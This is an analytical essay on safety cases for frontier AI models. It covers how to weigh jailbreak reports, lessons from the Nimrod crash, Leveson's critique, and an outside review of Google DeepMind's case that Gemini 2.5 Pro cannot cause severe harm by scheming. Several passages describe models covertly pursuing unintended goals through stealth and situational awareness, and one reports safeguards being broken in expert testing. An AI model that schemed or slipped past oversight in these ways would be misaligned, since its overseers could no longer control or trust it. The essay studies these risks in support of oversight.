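A reported jailbreak has to be confirmed before it can outweigh many failed searches. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a team would find a universal jailbreak in half of weak systems and in no strong ones. If ten independent teams find nothing, the chance that the safeguards are weak falls to about 0.1%. If an eleventh team then finds a jailbreak that the developer can reproduce, that chance rises to 100%. If that team only claims to have found one, and teams falsely report jailbreaks in 1% of strong systems, the chance rises only to about 5%. The developer should therefore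 try to reproduce a reported jailbreak within hours.

A confirmed jailbreak should change the verdict only if the safety case depended on there being no such jailbreak. This is hard to judge for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's standard of "considerable time and effort" was too vague for a reviewer to tell whether results that took experts a few hours contradicted it. If OpenAI had specified 100 hours for an expert team with the Institute's level of access, those results would have required it to stop the release or openly change the standard.

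Null results matter most when no one has found a failure. In that case, the testers' track record and whether they tested the final version should count for more than the hours they spent.

Evidence from comparable models and the record of past misuse should usually get the least weight. It can show only that a given weakness in the safeguards matters less than it seems, not that the safeguards work. It can also stop supporting the case even if the developer's own model hasn't changed.

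### Cautious inputs or best estimates?

Developers can allow for uncertainty by making cautious assumptions, which can change a result. The table gives Astra's scores on OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology. Astra refused to answer some questions, which could make its scores understate its capability, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count each refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
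|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the thresholds on the ordinary scores and three on the cautious ones. The true result for practical know-how is probably between 63.3% and 90%, because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. Caution is reasonable here because, if OpenAI is wrong, it will only have added some unnecessary safeguards.

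Cautious assumptions are harder to justify when a developer multiplies many of them. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four independent inputs, and each has a 5% chance of being more than twice its best estimate. Doubling all four makes the risk estimate 16 times higher, but all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the uncertainty in each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the original risk estimate has only a 5% chance of being more than four times too low, and about a one in 2,000 chance of being more than 16 times too low. A developer who wanted 95% confidence and doubled every input would have applied a far stricter standard than intended.

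It is usually better to give each input a best estimate and a range, calculate the range of the result, and then apply caution once, for example by requiring the result's 95% upper bound to be below the limit. Reviewers can then debate how cautious to be without revisiting every input. But the developer must account for any links between the inputs. If one mistaken belief about attackers would make all four inputs too low together, the 95% upper bound is 16 times the best estimate.

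This approach doesn't work if nobody can give a sensible range. The developer might then assume a deliberately bad case, such as a jailbreak becoming public on the first day. If the release is still acceptable, the exact probability doesn't matter. If it isn't, the developer needs evidence on how quickly jailbreaks spread. Failing a worst-case test doesn't by itself show that the model is too dangerous to release.

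### Do the benefits belong in the same judgement?

Anthropic says its policy is meant to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their downsides, and Google DeepMind's proportionality clause also allows benefits to be considered. Withholding a model can lead to deaths if it would have sped up medical research or helped hospitals fix their software.

But benefits are easy to exaggerate, and the company that estimates them profits from the release. The people who gain may also differ from those at risk. For example, someone who never uses the model could die in an epidemic it helped to cause.

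Even large benefits may not justify weak safeguards. In the earlier worked example, the release adds 495 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 114 with them. Suppose the unprotected model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, and the safeguards would wrongly block enough research to reduce this to 980. Both versions would save more people than they kill, but the protected version is far better because it prevents 381 deaths and saves only 20 fewer lives. A developer should therefore compare the benefits and harms of several ways to release the model, including a narrower release, and not just check that one of them does more good than harm.

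Some benefits belong in the risk estimate because they reduce the harm it covers, as when defenders use the model to prevent attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such benefits out of their example, but explain that the uplift model can include them by lowering the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. The developer should still report added and prevented harm separately, since the evidence for each may be very different.

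Other benefits, such as faster drug discovery or higher revenue, belong in a separate decision. The decision-maker can make it using the two limits that other industries use. Suppose a regulator sets them at 20 and 200 expected deaths a year. No benefit would justify a release above 200, and the developer would need no special justification below 20. At 114, which is between the limits, the developer would have to show that it has taken every reasonable measure to reduce the risk, and the decision-maker could then consider whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Keeping the safety case and the claims about benefits in separate documents lets a reader see how much risk the decision-maker accepted and why.

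## Where do safety cases go wrong, and who should check them?

A developer usually writes the safety case for its own model and chooses the evidence with a launch date in mind. Someone who reads only the finished document may not notice what is missing.

### Common weaknesses

Several clear examples come from a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, but a safety case about misuse could have the same weaknesses. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

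They could not tell if Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as research. Its scope was also unclear, because the "internal deployment" it covers could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define the term. It had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

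A safety case can also come out too late for outsiders to influence the decision. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, but Google DeepMind didn't publish this safety case until May. The outside review followed in April 2026, after Google had released newer models.

The tested safeguards may differ from the ones users get. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute had tested them. The difference is smaller in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, where the developer may patch the safeguards more often during testing than after release. They call this difference conservative because experts judge that a novice cannot use more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the tested safeguards are stronger than the released ones.

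Important claims may rest on expert opinion alone. The same example lists 20 pieces of evidence. Five consist entirely of "expert assessment", and two more depend on it partly. Four claims have no other support:

- The model can add significantly to the risk along only one route.
- The harmful requests in the tests represent what attackers would ask.
- The uplift model does not underestimate the current risk.
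- It does not underestimate the risk after a sudden failure of the safeguards either.

The first of these is better supported than the others because the experts are interpreting capability tests. Clymer and colleagues were only showing what a safety case might look like, so they had no real experts to cite. A developer would need to report who the experts were, what they had seen and how much they disagreed. Relevant expertise doesn't guarantee a good estimate, as the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial showed.

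Finally, the writers may have reached their conclusion before they looked at the evidence. The best-documented example is a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and later summarised what had gone wrong with the aircraft's safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

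The air force had paid the original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write the safety case. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The writers had not addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started, although fuel ran close to very hot pipes there.

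The Haddon-Cave review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise, according to passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The flying record was weak evidence of safety, and the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks. An AI developer's few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety.

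Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and hard to read, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote some of them. He also warned that complicated diagrams of claims and evidence, some of them yards long, can make a weak argument look thorough.

Checking the documents had not helped much. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of looking at what happened in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

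Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the military to keep them. He proposed making them shorter, writing them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins reports that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the British military's current manual for air safety cases, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

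### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem with safety cases is more basic than poor workmanship. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes her as probably their most prominent critic. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People making such an argument are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to notice evidence for their conclusion and overlook or explain away evidence against it.

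Selective reporting can badly distort a safety case even if every statement in it is true. Suppose weak safeguards have a 50% chance of surviving any one red-team exercise, and a developer commissions six independent exercises. The safeguards have a 98% chance of surviving at least one. A developer that describes only its most "realistic" exercise, and decides which one that was after seeing the results, will almost always have a success to report. Readers can correct for this only if the developer lists all six exercises, preferably before the first one starts.

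Leveson (2014), writing on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that regulators should instead prescribe a process, because a company following a required process doesn't get to choose which information the regulator sees. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of bias.

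Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil and gas, published a detailed reply to Leveson's 2011 paper. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he agrees that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why the British and Australian systems rely so heavily on a regulator that challenges each case. He also points out that rules don't remove the difficulty of proving safety, because whoever writes a rule is implicitly claiming that people who follow it will be safe. Leveson had compared safety cases with the rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson thinks those rules work because the submarines are much alike and have a single operator, whereas oil platforms vary widely and belong to many companies.

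Frontier AI looks more like the oil platforms, because models and safeguards change within months and nobody yet knows which process would be enough. But Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias depends on a regulator with the staff and authority to reject a weak argument. Where AI developers judge their own cases, Leveson's objection is stronger than it is for offshore oil. Developers could keep safety cases and still adopt part of her solution by accepting a requirement to always report the results of a fixed list of tests.

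### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is poor. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents kept recurring in the North Sea oil industry until it adopted safety cases, and then stopped. This is encouraging, but Zotov does not compare the industry with similar operations that did not adopt them, and other things changed over the same period. Major accidents are also rare. If one happened every ten years on average before the change, there would be a 14% chance of none in the next 20 years even if safety cases made no difference.

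Leveson claimed the opposite, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that published North Sea data don't support her. Even if she were right, the reason may be that governments are more likely to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

There is better evidence for a smaller benefit, that the British rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra that found good support for this. Some companies had never examined their operations so rigorously before writing a safety case. The review found mixed views on whether safety culture improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

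Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases at the University of York and are broadly sympathetic to them, judge the evidence for their value to be "poor". In *Safety Cases*, they explain that companies rarely publish their cases or share data, and that duplicating an expensive safety process to create a control group is unlikely to get approval. Most other safety activities have the same problem. They therefore think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, since the money could pay for something else.

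AI developers could cheaply test whether safety cases help reviewers notice mistakes. A developer could plant a serious flaw in the evidence for an imaginary release, give half of a group of reviewers a safety case and the other half the plain test reports, and count how many in each half find the flaw. This wouldn't show that safety cases prevent disasters.

### What AI developers have left out

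Feakins, Habli and Morgan examine how AI researchers have adapted the format in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which they presented in 2026. They conclude that AI safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and flight tests are only one of the later checks. AI researchers mostly take a finished model and argue from tests that it is safe to release. According to Feakins and his co-authors, this tends to leave out:

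- decisions made before and during training, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to use a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor
- a systematic search for hazards, with a log of each one and the action needed
- a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the risk that remains or pay to reduce it further
- the organisation's safety culture, which some AI researchers have treated as relevant mainly to less capable systems.

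They find faults in the arguments too. The AI Security Institute's template for inability arguments includes the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template attaches test evidence directly to this claim without explaining why the evidence is enough.

The criticism about timing matters for misuse. A red team starts work after the model has been trained, perhaps weeks before launch. If the tests go badly, the developer can add another classifier, but it can hardly retrain the model without the dangerous material. Had the developer started the safety case before training, it would have had to consider leaving that material out while this was still practical.

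The paper also challenges the main reason for using safety cases in AI, which is that other high-risk industries use them. The evidence that safety cases work is weak even in those industries, and little of it would apply to AI if developers borrowed the name but dropped the methods.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that developers focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and his co-authors agree that a document written merely to confirm that a system is safe is "paper safety". But they say that a proper safety case gathers evidence on the risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to the AI version of safety cases.

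Their example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows the limits of this approach. The developer notes that it cannot remove all dangerous information from the training data. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safety training because refusals are imperfect, and asks the risk owner to decide on the remaining risk. This makes the responsibilities clear, but Feakins and his co-authors don't estimate how much risk each step removes. A record of careful development can't show how long an attacker needs to find a jailbreak either. The developer still needs the red-teaming and risk estimates that AI researchers have concentrated on.

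### Inside the review of Google DeepMind's case

Six people did the outside review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, each working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement. The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method Barrett had also used in the earlier study of confidence.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too quickly on one person's view. They then listed ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for reasons to doubt each step of the argument, and weighed the test results. They also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. Following advice from Leveson, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's tendency to look for signs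 that it was safe.

Google DeepMind's argument was roughly this:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Barrett and colleagues challenged the first premise with examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In each case, one change to an important system got past the ordinary checks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

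The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection to the word "needs". The Knight Capital loss is less useful because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often an employee or a model could cause such damage on purpose. But Google DeepMind had offered little evidence for its claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

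On the second premise, the reviewers thought the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would also lack the ability in real use. They reached a similar conclusion about awareness. They chose not to publish numerical estimates of the evidence's strength because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

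The reviewers also lacked a good deal of information:

- whether the "AI model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards
- which staff would use it, for what, and under what oversight
- any analysis of hazards beyond the published paper
- why the company considered the doubts it had listed itself to be acceptable
- what would make the safety case expire.

The missing expiry condition is especially concerning because some abilities that would undermine the argument, such as situational awareness, also make a model more useful, so the company is probably working to improve them.

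Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers provide all of this, say which parts of their case are weakest, and state which decision the case supports. If evidence is too sensitive to publish, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's. Barrett and colleagues, like Feakins, also want evidence about the company's processes and organisation, because tests of a model's behaviour are not enough for such a high-stakes decision.

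The reviewers judged Google DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict if the company meant it as research. They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing it. A company that had published nothing would have escaped the criticism, and the reviewers worried that their work might discourage others from publishing. Requiring all developers to publish their safety cases would remove this disadvantage.

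### Who should do the checking?

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written "in-house" because the air force, which flew the Nimrod, had left the manufacturer to write its safety case. His recommendation is compatible with outside review. An AI developer that hosts its own model is both manufacturer and operator. It should write the safety case because it knows the system best, but someone else should challenge the case because the developer profits from the release.

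| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal board | Potentially everything | Low, since it belongs to the company that wants to release | Yes, if company policy gives it a veto and managers respect it |
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to share | High, though it may need the developer's goodwill | None in Britain |
| Hired auditor | Set by contract | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Only if a law or contract makes approval a condition |
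| Evaluator embedded in the company | Potentially continuous, including late changes | Better if someone else pays, but working closely with staff may weaken it | None without a separate rule |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | High, if it has its own experts | Yes, if the law provides it |
| Outside researchers | Published documents | High | None |

Today, an internal board is the only reviewer in the table that can usually both see everything and stop a release. Google DeepMind's governance body has this role. But outsiders can't tell how strongly such a board challenges the company unless the company publishes the board's objections and what happened to them. A record of releases the board delayed would be good evidence that it does challenge the company.

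A government institute can test a model itself as well as read the evidence about it. But when the AI Security Institute broke the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. Without legal powers, an institute can at most embarrass a developer whose safety case is weak.

An auditor chosen by the developer may hold back objections for fear of losing the next contract. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from developers. The regulator should also specify what auditors must check. If their only duty is to confirm that a company followed its own framework, they could repeat the mistake from Ladbroke Grove and never ask whether the framework is adequate.

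Embedded evaluators would be present when staff make late changes, which a short audit could easily miss, so they could confirm that the safeguards being shipped are the ones the red team attacked. They should be able to report concerns outside the company without its permission, because otherwise they would have little more independence than an internal team.

Regulators can have the most power, but they need expertise to use it well. Offshore platform operators in Britain and Australia must write a safety case, which the regulator scrutinizes. Wilkinson thinks this works partly because those regulators have had higher status and salaries than their American counterparts. AI regulators would have to recruit from a field where companies pay far more.

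The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's fines for companies that break their own frameworks. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it might act only after people have started using a dangerous model, and it cannot recall copies of published weights.

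The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that the American government could take a model offline without having a regular system for reviewing safety cases. A regulator that had already read the safety case would at least have known which claims Amazon's report contradicted.

No reviewer in the table combines full access, independence and the power to stop a release, so they need to work together. Embedded evaluators could check the final safeguards, a government institute could attack them, and outside reviewers could look for gaps in the argument. The regulator could then block the release until the developer had answered the reviewers' serious objections in writing.

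Reading and challenging the argument takes less work than the rest of the check. The review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months. At that rate, a regulator could review 20 releases a year with about seven full-time staff, though a proper exchange with each developer would take longer. Six full-time people could finish the same review in about three weeks if they could divide the work neatly. A developer that wants to launch quickly should therefore send out a draft while its red team is still testing.
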